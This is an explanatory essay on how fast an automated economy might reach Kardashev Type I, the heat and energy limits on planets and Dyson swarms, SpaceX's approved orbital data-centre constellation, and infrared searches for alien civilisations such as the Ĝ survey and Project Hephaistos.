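Even this estimate is generous, because it leaves out losses in batteries and transmission lines. With those losses, the full design needs about 1.5 times as much panel area per watt delivered as using the power on the spot would. Covering all the land would then deliver about 4 PW, for a K of 0.96. A solar-powered civilisation would have to build on the oceans or in space to reach Type I.

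### How long would Type I take?

Humanity is about nine doublings short of Type I. The table compares how long they would take at the growth rates above.

| What sets the pace | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time to Type I |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend of 1965–2024 | 0.02 | 34 years | 310 years |
| Automated economy on today's solar power | 0.48 | 17 months | 13 years |
| Automated economy, current technology | 1.15 | 7 months | 5.4 years |
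| The same with free energy | 1.5 | 5.5 months | 4.2 years |
| One-year solar system, today's capital needs | 7.8 | 32 days | 10 months |
| One-year solar system, with delays | 16 | 16 days | 5 months |

These times measure growth rates against a threshold and are not forecasts. In the last two rows, for example, land would run out shortly before the ninth doubling. The times also cover only the energy supply, including the energy needed to build its factories. The rest of today's industry could not grow as fast, as the free-energy row shows. For the whole economy to double every 16 days, the makers of machine tools, robots and chips would need to raise their growth rates about tenfold.

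The table also assumes that the economy starts with the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two to double again. If total energy use followed the same path and the other seven doublings came at the rates above, humanity would reach Type I after about 10 years with current technology or 16 with solar power.

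The one-year solar system would also take time to start up, because someone would first have to build a fleet of the new panels and the factories for it. Once that fleet matched all of today's solar power, about 0.3 TW, it would need 15 doublings to reach Type I, or about eight months at 16 days each.

### The technology nobody has deployed

Perovskite cells of the kind Binder proposes have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and he assumes 25% for a finished panel. Manufacturers do not yet make these cells on a large scale, and the panels would have to survive a year outdoors behind thin protective layers. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

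Moderate shortfalls would matter little. If the panels took twice as much energy to make, the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 12. Panels that failed after three months would still last longer than five doublings take. Without the catalyst, the batteries would return about 50% of the energy put into them instead of 55%. Failing completely to make cheap, thin cells would be much more serious, because growth would then depend on panels more like today's.

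The doubling time also leaves out the time needed to develop these technologies. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances but does not estimate how quickly AI would make them. Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has studied how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers precisely define a technology, state their assumptions about AI, and then estimate the time or resources such AI would need to develop it. The assumptions might include the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machines they control.

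Binder's solar system design is the only public example Epoch AI could think of, and it covers only part of this programme. It specifies the technology and assumes abundant robot labour, but it doesn't show how the answer would change if AI were ten times faster or had few laboratories.

Epoch AI defends such studies by citing past successes, including Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, made 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI concedes that it chose these cases to make the point and that a full record of attempts might look worse. It also responds to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. It argues that a superintelligence could do at least as much as weaker AI, so if a billion AI systems at the level of human experts could develop a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

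### Chips, robots and the last human tasks

Energy and bulk metals are the easiest parts of an economy to analyse using physics. Binder acknowledges that vehicles, robots and chips need much longer supply chains and could hold growth back more. In the discussion below Part 1, one reader suggests that chip production could be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that producers can allow for long lead times by starting to expand earlier. He adds that he has not investigated the question in detail.

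His answer is weaker than it looks, because an industry with a small share of capital can still stop all the others if they need its product, and because the input-output tables average the hardest manufacturing steps with easier ones. Another reader points out that production of older types of chip would be much easier to scale up than production of the most advanced. That would help with the converters in solar power systems, which use ordinary silicon switches, but the AI that runs the robots may need better chips.

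Tasks that resist automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", could also hold growth back. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That growth is a little over four of the nine doublings to Type I, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

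### Demand and permission

Another reader of Part 1 asks who would buy so many goods. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which accounts for the first three or four doublings. Beyond that, demand would have to come from new kinds of consumption, from computing, or from rivalry. Countries and companies that reinvest most of their output would soon outgrow those that don't, and a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Growth could therefore plausibly continue after people have what they want, driven more by rivalry than by consumer demand.

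Binder accepts that government regulation will slow the build-out, but he doubts that regulation could prevent it. He writes that "someone would say yes," because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its host far richer within a few years. He also discussed why competition makes restraint unstable in a July 2026 interview, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider the possibility that authoritarian states might lose the race to develop advanced AI but still win the industrial one.

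Grilo (2026), who reposted Binder's interview in September, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's claim in Part 1 is also conditional. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right about that.

Competition is more likely to prevent a permanent worldwide ban than long local delays. Factories can move to a permissive country, but solar power needs land wherever the factories are. With storage and transmission, 1 PW of solar power would take about 38 million square kilometres, an area larger than Africa. Nobody could assemble that much land in a few permissive states, so a large part of the world would have to consent or be defeated for growth to reach this scale.

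## What limits energy use on Earth, and what would moving into space change?

Heat, as well as land, limits energy use on Earth. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. If humanity used hundreds of times more energy, the planet would become noticeably warmer. Collecting energy and shedding heat in space would avoid this limit. In November 2026, an American regulator approved a plan for computing satellites that its developer calls a step towards Type II.

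### The Earth's heat balance

The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared radiation, and its temperature settles where the two are equal. If people add heat from fuel or nuclear reactions, the surface warms until the extra infrared carries that heat away. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam write the balance in *Waste Heat and Habitability* as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT^4.

S is the sunlight arriving at the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction reflected, about 0.3. The division by 4 is there because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. Q is the heat people add to each square metre, and τ allows for the infrared that the atmosphere sends back down. If the temperature is T₀ without the added heat, the warming is

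ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1].

Suppose a civilisation produced Type I power, 10^16 watts, from nuclear fusion on the Earth's surface:

1. Dividing by the Earth's area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres gives a Q of 19.6 watts per square metre.
2. The absorbed sunlight is 1,360 × 0.7 / 4, or 238 watts per square metre, so the added heat is 8.2% of it.
3. The fourth root of 1.082 is 1.020. With a T₀ of 288 kelvin, the warming is 5.8 °C.

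Humanity's current energy use adds only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have emitted trap about 70 times as much heat.

The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it holds the atmosphere fixed. Balbi and Lingam tested it on the waste heat projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

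### How much power could an Earth-like planet support?

Balbi and Lingam consider several dangerous levels of warming. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, according to simulations of how extinctions spread through food webs. Warming of 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for people because of heat stress. With about 42 °C of warming, a "moist greenhouse" could begin, in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the planet gradually loses its water.

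They also calculate a general ceiling on a planet's energy use by imagining a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone (the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water on its surface) and adding heat until the total matches the starlight at the hot inner edge. They report a maximum K of about 0.85 to 0.9, which is 3.2 × 10^14 to 10^15 watts, or 17 to 53 times humanity's present power. At 2% growth a year, humanity would reach it in 140 to 200 years.

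This ceiling seems much too low, probably because of a slip in units. By their own temperature formula, 10^15 watts would warm the Earth by only 0.6 °C, which is nowhere near enough to boil away an ocean. For a star like the Sun, the two edges of the habitable zone differ by about 0.67 times the sunlight the Earth receives, or 910 watts per square metre. Putting 910 into their formula for the ceiling gives a K of 1.17. Putting in 0.67 gives 0.85, the value they report. (The formula also multiplies by the planet's whole surface, although starlight falls on a disc with a quarter of that area. Correcting for this as well lowers K to 1.11.)

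The temperature formula gives more believable limits:

| | Power (W) | K | Warming | Times present power | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.73 | 0.01 °C | 1 | 0 |
| Reported ceiling, low end | 3.2 × 10^14 | 0.85 | 0.2 °C | 17 | 140 |
| Reported ceiling, high end | 10^15 | 0.90 | 0.6 °C | 53 | 200 |
| Possible biodiversity collapse | 1.0 × 10^16 | 1.00 | 6 °C | 550 | 320 |
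| Large areas uninhabitable | 2.2 × 10^16 | 1.03 | 12 °C | 1,100 | 360 |
| Moist greenhouse | 8.8 × 10^16 | 1.09 | 42 °C | 4,600 | 430 |

So a planet that makes its own heat could reach roughly Type I before the damage became catastrophic, but could not go far beyond it. The error affects the dates less than the power, because at 2% growth even a tenfold cut in waste heat would delay each threshold by only about 116 years. An automated economy that doubled its energy use every year or two could reach the limit within decades.

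### Does using sunlight avoid the problem?

Sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway adds no heat when people use it first. A solar panel warms the planet only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected back into space. For panels that reflect a fraction A_s of the light, Balbi and Lingam calculate the added heat as

P × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s),

where P is the power the panels absorb. Perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts for each watt absorbed. Type I power from such panels would warm the Earth by about 1.8 °C instead of 5.8 °C. Each warming threshold would come at 3.3 times the power, which adds 0.05 to K and takes another 60 years or so at 2% growth.

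This assumes that the panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. A black panel with an efficiency of 25% adds 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant adds about three, so solar power keeps an advantage, but a smaller one than the formula suggests. On the other hand, clouds reflect much of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground would not change that. A dark panel also adds much more heat on pale desert sand than on a dark roof.

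Perfect black panels covering the whole planet would collect all the sunlight that reaches it, giving a Kardashev rating (K) of 1.12, but they would also make the Earth about 27 °C warmer. Beaming down extra power from space would add to the heat.

People could offset this heat by reflecting sunlight with particles in the atmosphere or shades in space. Cancelling the heat from Type I power would mean blocking about 8% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which would also reduce the supply of solar power. Balbi and Lingam also mention moving the planet farther from the Sun. An orbit about 4% wider would have the same effect. Otherwise, they expect a technological species to stop increasing its energy use, destroy its own habitat, or move its industry into space, where it can spread its radiators over a far larger area.

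### Starlight and mass as limits

Away from the planet's surface, the supply of energy becomes the main limit. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Jacob Haqq-Misra, Clément Vidal and George Profitiliotis argue that the Kardashev scale is best understood as a "luminosity limit", the most power a civilisation could draw from starlight within a given region. On this reading, the scale's types are upper limits, not predictions of how civilisations will grow. No civilisation could quite reach these limits, because some useful energy is always lost.

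They draw the limit as a line through Type I, at the radius of the Earth, and a "Type IV" civilisation that uses the whole observable universe:

E = 10^13.4 × R^1.5,

where E is joules per year and R is the region's radius in metres. The line is a poor guide between those points. They place Type II at a radius of 3.5 × 10^13 metres, far beyond Neptune, but collectors could catch all the Sun's light much closer in. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would collect more than 30,000 times what the line allows. The physical limit is simply the total light of the stars in the region.

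This matters for the cases that supposedly exceed the limit, such as star-lifting, which means removing matter from a star to prolong its life. By their figures, star-lifting would take 2.4 × 10^31 to 2.4 × 10^33 joules a year. That is above their limit but at most a fifth of the Sun's output, so ordinary sunlight could power it.

A civilisation that consumed a star's matter could use more energy than one that only collected starlight. Vidal has proposed that some double stars, in which a dense object pulls gas from its companion, might be living or technological systems, which he calls "stellivores". Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that the average white dwarf of this kind uses 2.4 × 10^38 joules a year, about 20,000 times the Sun's output. Their values for neutron stars and black holes are over 100 times higher. Such systems draw in gas and release energy without technology, so their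 energy use alone is no evidence for Vidal's idea.

Such a civilisation would still be limited by the mass available to it. By E = mc², the Sun's mass is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 joules. The Sun will release less than 0.1% of that as light over ten billion years. Converting all of the Sun's mass to energy at a steady rate over the same period would supply about 1,500 times its present output, for a K of 2.38. The white dwarf in the example would use up a Sun's worth of mass-energy in about 750 million years, and the black hole would do so in less than a million.

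### Building a Dyson swarm from Mercury

Collecting most of the Sun's light would take a swarm of satellites with a vast total area. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed building one by dismantling Mercury. They used this scheme as an example of what known physics allows, to argue that a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies.

A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would cover it with 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The satellites would be mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

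The scheme starts small and uses each batch of collectors to power the making of the next. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power;
- a tenth of that power launches material, and the rest goes to processing it or is lost;
- half the material is suitable for collectors;
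- processing material and putting the finished collectors into orbit takes five years.

The first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power, used for five years, could launch about 5 million tonnes of material. Half of that material would make about 670 square kilometres of collectors, so each five-year cycle multiplies the power about 670-fold. Six cycles are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet is used up in the last four. At an efficiency of one-third, the finished swarm would supply 1.3 × 10^26 watts, for a K of 2.01.

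Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. Their arithmetic partly supports this, since the job would still take less than 90 years if each cycle multiplied the power only tenfold. But they assume that processing takes five years however much material there is. Their model has no separate allowance for building the mines, launchers and factories, which would also have to grow 670-fold in each cycle. That means doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the seven-month doubling that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy with current technology. Armstrong and Sandberg also acknowledge that Mercury's hot core might be difficult to cool.

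### Could Mercury stand the heat?

Heat is a more serious problem for the launch machinery. In the scheme, most of the power sent to Mercury turns into heat there, which the planet can shed only from its surface. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman calculates that directing the Sun's whole output at Mercury would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvin. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000.

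The time needed therefore depends on how hot the machinery can run. The first column of times below uses the blogger's generous assumption that launching produces only as much heat as useful work. The second uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one-tenth and treats all the remaining power as heat.

| Surface temperature | Half the power lifts material | A tenth lifts material |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
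| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 50 years | 480 years |

The 31-year schedule is therefore not credible for dismantling all of Mercury, but a swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. The films alone would take one five-hundredth of Mercury. At 2,000 kelvin, launching that much material would take about 25 years, even if nine-tenths of the power became heat.

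Thequantummilkman also suggests mining asteroids, which are spread out and so can lose heat more easily. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but that would be more than enough for films this thin. Most of the other proposals look weaker. Storing the heat in Mercury's interior, for example, would melt the planet within hours at full power.

A finished swarm would also need constant maintenance. Based on his calculations, the astronomer Brian Lacki expects collisions to destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years (summarised in Project Dyson, 2026). Grouping the satellites into separate rings would delay the collisions but not prevent them.

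### A million satellites and Kardashev II

On 30 January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

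The attraction of putting data centres in orbit is that they would have sunlight without nights or clouds and would not have to wait for a grid connection. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that some of the satellites would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time, while others in different orbits would handle peaks in demand. The plan is not meant to keep the Earth from overheating, since data centres on the ground add almost nothing to the planet's heat.

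SpaceX's application describes launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. At 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, that would add 100 gigawatts a year, as Converge Digest explains. On the Kardashev scale, 100 gigawatts (10^11 watts) corresponds to a K of 0.5. It is 0.5% of humanity's present power and 2.6 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output, and adding it would raise humanity's K by 0.0002. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts every year, it would reach Type II in 10^15 years. If the total kept doubling instead, it would need about 50 doublings.

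Satellites this close to the Earth could never capture enough energy for a Type II civilisation, which would need collectors in orbit around the Sun. A shell of satellites 1,000 kilometres up could catch at most 2.3 × 10^17 watts, for a K of 1.14, and would leave the Earth in darkness. The project can reasonably be called a "first step" only in the sense that it could teach people how to mass-produce and operate large numbers of solar-powered machines in space.

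Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the plan's full million satellites at 120 gigawatts, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

### Cooling and launch costs

SpaceX presents cooling as an advantage of space, while critics see it as one of the main obstacles, since a satellite has to radiate all its heat. SpaceX's first design, AI1, would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 at peak, according to TechSpot (2026). One rack of AI servers uses roughly that much. Tom's Hardware reports that AI1 would have up to 110 square metres of radiators. The International Space Station uses 422 square metres to shed about 70 kilowatts, so AI1 would have to shed roughly seven times as much heat per square metre.

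Ideal radiators giving off heat to dark space from both faces could shed 120 kilowatts at about 40 °C and 150 kilowatts at about 58 °C. If the 110 square metres already counts both faces, the temperatures would be about 100 and 120 °C, which would be much harder on the chips. Heat from the Sun and the Earth would make cooling harder in either case. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, answers critics by pointing to its fleet of more than 10,000 satellites, but those relay internet traffic and do not carry racks of AI chips. The radiators clearly can work, so the dispute is about whether they can be light, cheap and reliable enough.

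Weight matters because every kilogram has to be launched. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that orbital data centres could compete with those on Earth if launches cost about $100 per kilogram and the servers and cooling systems became somewhat lighter. At $50 per kilogram and with much lighter equipment, they might be cheaper. AI1 supplies about 70 kilowatts per tonne, so equipment supplying a gigawatt at that ratio would weigh around 14,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $1.4 billion at $100 per kilogram and $14 billion at $1,000.

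Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only rocket currently on track for the job. Adding 100 gigawatts a year at AI1's weight would mean launching 1.4 million tonnes annually, or about 39 flights a day at 100 tonnes each.

### Crowded orbits

Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat, which compete with SpaceX, objected that the satellites would crowd low orbits. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. It treated each orbital path as a ring-shaped tube one kilometre across. The tubes for the 1,544 paths in its example layout do fill about 0.005% of that volume. But the calculation doesn't include the number of satellites, so putting ten times as many on each path would give the same answer.

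In that layout, the busiest paths hold more than 11,000 satellites each, spaced about four kilometres apart. Each satellite is 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Satellites on the same path move together, so the main dangers are failed satellites drifting out of place and objects crossing the path at high speed. SpaceX's better argument is its record. It says it has launched more than 10,000 satellites without seriously restricting anyone's launch times, and has only one inactive satellite in orbit. But that fleet is about a hundredth of the size, and a failure rate that is harmless now could leave many more dead satellites among a million.

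Astronomers object that the satellites would spoil observations of the night sky. SpaceX aims to make them too faint to see with the naked eye, but sensitive telescopes would still detect them. The company also promises to study how frequent launches and satellites burning up affect the atmosphere, and to deploy in phases so that it can make changes.

### Where the projects stand

The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the agency considered effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". The constellation, now named Starmind, is one of at least nine such projects by different companies. Five of the companies are American and need FCC approval, but only SpaceX has it so far.

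SpaceX asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but the FCC requires it to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million.

SpaceX itself aims to launch much faster. Its stock-market filing of May 2026 gives a long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). At that rate, it would launch the whole approved constellation in about 14 months. In February, Musk predicted "a few hundred gigawatts per year" within about five years, which is more each year than the entire constellation would supply. SpaceX would still meet the FCC's deadlines if it had launched only a tenth of the constellation, about 12 gigawatts, by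 2035.

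## Have astronomers found any civilisation using energy on a stellar scale?

Astronomers have found no such civilisation, despite searching about 100,000 galaxies and millions of nearby stars. This matters for forecasts because whatever might lead humanity to reach Type II or III would presumably lead other technological species to do the same. Some of them could have started billions of years ago, and their waste heat should be visible in infrared light.

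### Why other civilisations might be visible

In 1975, Michael Hart argued that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) write in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about a million years, so it could have made the trip 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They also cite an estimate that three-quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun.

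Hart concluded that humanity is alone in the galaxy because he had seen no sign of alien visitors. Vidal and colleagues reject this because hardly anyone has looked systematically for alien probes or their traces, even in the solar system.

Other galaxies offer a better test. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* that, by Hart's reasoning, most galaxies should be either full of spacefaring life or empty of it, because a species that kept expanding would fill its galaxy in a brief part of the galaxy's history.

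### How the Ĝ search measures waste heat

Ĝ stands for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies". *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (Wright, Griffith and colleagues, 2014) describes a civilisation's energy budget with four quantities, each a fraction of the starlight available to it. The available starlight is the light that reaches the planet for a planetary civilisation, or the output of a whole star or galaxy for a larger one.

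| Symbol | Meaning | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| α | Starlight collected | 10^-7 |
| ε | Energy from other sources, such as fuel | 10^-4 |
| γ | Waste heat radiated | 10^-4 |
| ν | Energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio | negligible |

(Solar power has since raised humanity's α to about 2 × 10^-6.)

Over time, the energy coming in must equal the energy going out:

α + ε = γ + ν.

A civilisation that runs on starlight and loses almost all of that energy as heat therefore has a γ equal to its α, whatever it uses the energy for.

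Waste heat is easier to detect than missing starlight. If a star has temperature T_s and the waste heat has temperature T_w, the civilisation multiplies the infrared brightness at long wavelengths by about

1 − α + γ(T_s/T_w)^3.

Suppose a civilisation captures 15% of the light of a 4,000 K star and gives off its heat at 255 K. The star's visible light falls by only 15%, but the full equation gives an increase in infrared brightness by a factor of about 135 at 22 micrometres and 30 at 12, wavelengths astronomers have searched. Such increases would be very conspicuous. The approximate formula gives a factor of about 580, which is too high at these wavelengths because the formula applies only to much longer ones.

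The main difficulty is that dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. A high γ could therefore indicate a civilisation or just a dusty galaxy, while a low γ limits how much starlight either could be absorbing.

### A survey of 100,000 galaxies

Griffith and colleagues used data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared in 2010. They selected objects that appeared as more than points of light in the WISE data, removed obvious stars and crowded regions, and inspected images of about 76,000 of the rest. They then catalogued the 563 reddest.

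None of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that the WISE telescope could resolve turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that they could be turning more than 50% of it into waste heat, but natural causes could also explain their brightness. One of them is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and new stars.

Astronomers found no galaxies above the 85% threshold among the 100,000 searched. If the search would have detected every such galaxy, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies have a civilisation using that much energy. Wright and colleagues had already concluded from a first look at the data that Type III civilisations, as Kardashev defined them, are very rare in the nearby universe.

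How easily a Type III civilisation could be detected depends on the definition. Kardashev's Type III uses all the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way, while a civilisation at the fixed level of 10^36 watts would use only 2.5% of that light. In most galaxies, dust would easily hide that much waste heat, though a few per cent might be noticeable in a dust-free elliptical galaxy.

### Seven candidates among five million stars

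Searches for Dyson spheres in the Milky Way began with older infrared satellites. Carrigan (2010) reports in *Starry Messages* that one of these searches found only a few weak candidates in a region containing a million Sun-like stars.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched a larger sample for partial Dyson spheres. They combined WISE data with visible and near-infrared measurements of stars within about 1,000 light-years. They compared each star with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by collectors that captured at least 10% of the light and had temperatures of 100 to 700 K.

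| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Stars within 1,000 light-years | about 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness close to a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or other problems | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

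Of the 361 stars rejected at the last stage, 328 overlapped with another source of light.

The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, were all M-dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Their extra infrared light amounted to 3–16% of their total output. A civilisation that captured a tenth of the light of such a star would have about 10^24 watts, giving it a K of 1.8. Dust discs can produce a similar excess, but discs this bright are almost unknown around M-dwarfs. Suazo and colleagues still warned that it was "definitely premature" to attribute the excess to Dyson spheres.

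### What the candidates turned out to be

Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. M-dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves, so Ren's team suspected the signals came from distant galaxies behind the stars. They proposed a rare kind of galaxy in which a central black hole heats thick dust, making the galaxy bright in the mid-infrared but faint in visible light.

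Sharper radio images confirmed this for candidate G. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) found an active galaxy about five arcseconds from the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The shorter-wavelength infrared came from the star and the longer-wavelength excess from the galaxy. WISE had blended the two because its images blur together objects less than 6 to 12 arcseconds apart.

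Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to settle the cases of D and E. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the estimated temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to see as a separate object. The spectra show that both galaxies are billions of light-years away, and the stars themselves show no sign of excess infrared.

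A 2026 study of older observations, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, covers the other candidates and three found later (H, I and J).

| Candidates | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Background galaxy confirmed |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| A | Suggestive evidence; Webb results awaited |
| H, J | Possible background sources nearby, but not well aligned |
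| F, I | No background source found; not in the Webb programme |

Objects F and I remain unexplained, but that is weak evidence for anything unusual. The same archival study also found no clear contamination of D or E, but Webb found a galaxy behind each.

Suazo and colleagues had expected about two chance alignments between a star and a background galaxy. They multiplied the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind a star, about 1 in 90,000, by the 200,000 stars with clear WISE detections. But as Zackrisson and colleagues explain, some stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Using all five million stars instead gives about 60 alignments. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have caught some of them, but chance could still easily produce seven.

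It is less certain whether the proposed type of galaxy is common enough to explain every candidate. That would require at least 0.5 such galaxies per square degree of sky, about 16 times the density in the best-known catalogue. But that catalogue covers only the brighter ones, and fainter ones are probably much more numerous.

### What could explain the absence?

Let n be the average number of technological species that have arisen in a galaxy, and p the chance that any one of them goes on to use most of the galaxy's light. When such civilisations are rare, the share of galaxies containing one is about n × p. The Ĝ survey therefore implies that

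n × p < 3 × 10^-5.

The survey's result could mean that technological species are rare or that they rarely expand that far. If each galaxy has produced one such species on average, fewer than 1 in 33,000 of them can have expanded that far. If only one galaxy in a million has produced any, the result is consistent with all of them expanding.

Growth in energy use could level off for many reasons, including the heat limits on a planet's surface, a stable population and a lack of demand. The searches would miss almost all societies whose growth stopped early. Around a star like the Sun, a civilisation would need about 4 × 10^25 watts, two trillion times humanity's present power, to reach Project Hephaistos's 10% threshold.

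More efficient computers would hide a civilisation only if it chose to collect less energy as a result. They let it do more computing with the same energy, but a Dyson swarm gives off just as much heat however efficient its computers are. Ordinary computing has an efficiency limit, so to keep its energy use down, the civilisation would also have to stop increasing its demand for computation or make its computers largely reversible.

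Surveys might also miss some large civilisations. WISE is poorly suited to finding waste heat much colder than 100 K, but a shell around the Sun at 50 K would have to be about 60 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, with thousands of times the area of a shell at the Earth's distance. A civilisation might instead send energy away as a radio beam. Ren, Garrett and Siemion looked for radio emission from G's star and found none, though they could not have seen a narrow beam pointed elsewhere. These possibilities could explain why surveys missed particular civilisations, but they are less convincing if every large civilisation has to make the same unusual choice.

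### Are they waiting for a colder universe?

In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed a reason why many civilisations might make the same choice. According to their aestivation hypothesis, advanced civilisations are saving their energy until the universe is colder. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.

The argument starts from the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. As the universe expands, the microwave background will cool from 2.7 K towards a floor of roughly 10^-30 K, set by faint radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. At that temperature, a joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Reaching it would take more than a trillion years, but a civilisation that cared only about its total computation would be able to do far more of it by waiting.

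Such a civilisation would lose little by letting its stars shine while it was dormant, because starlight carries away only a tiny share of the stars' mass-energy. Its galaxy could therefore look natural.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument depends on a hidden assumption that a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating the cosmic background. A computer can also transfer entropy to anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be. For example, it can swap a random bit in its memory for a 0 from a store of known zeros, which clears that bit of memory and adds exactly one bit of entropy to the store. This exchange is the same at any temperature, so a colder universe would not improve it.

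Today's universe is full of matter that could absorb entropy in this way, so for now a civilisation has no need to wait. The assumption might hold in the distant future, when those reservoirs have run out. The reply seems to refute the claimed 10^30-fold advantage, though civilisations could still be waiting for some other reason.

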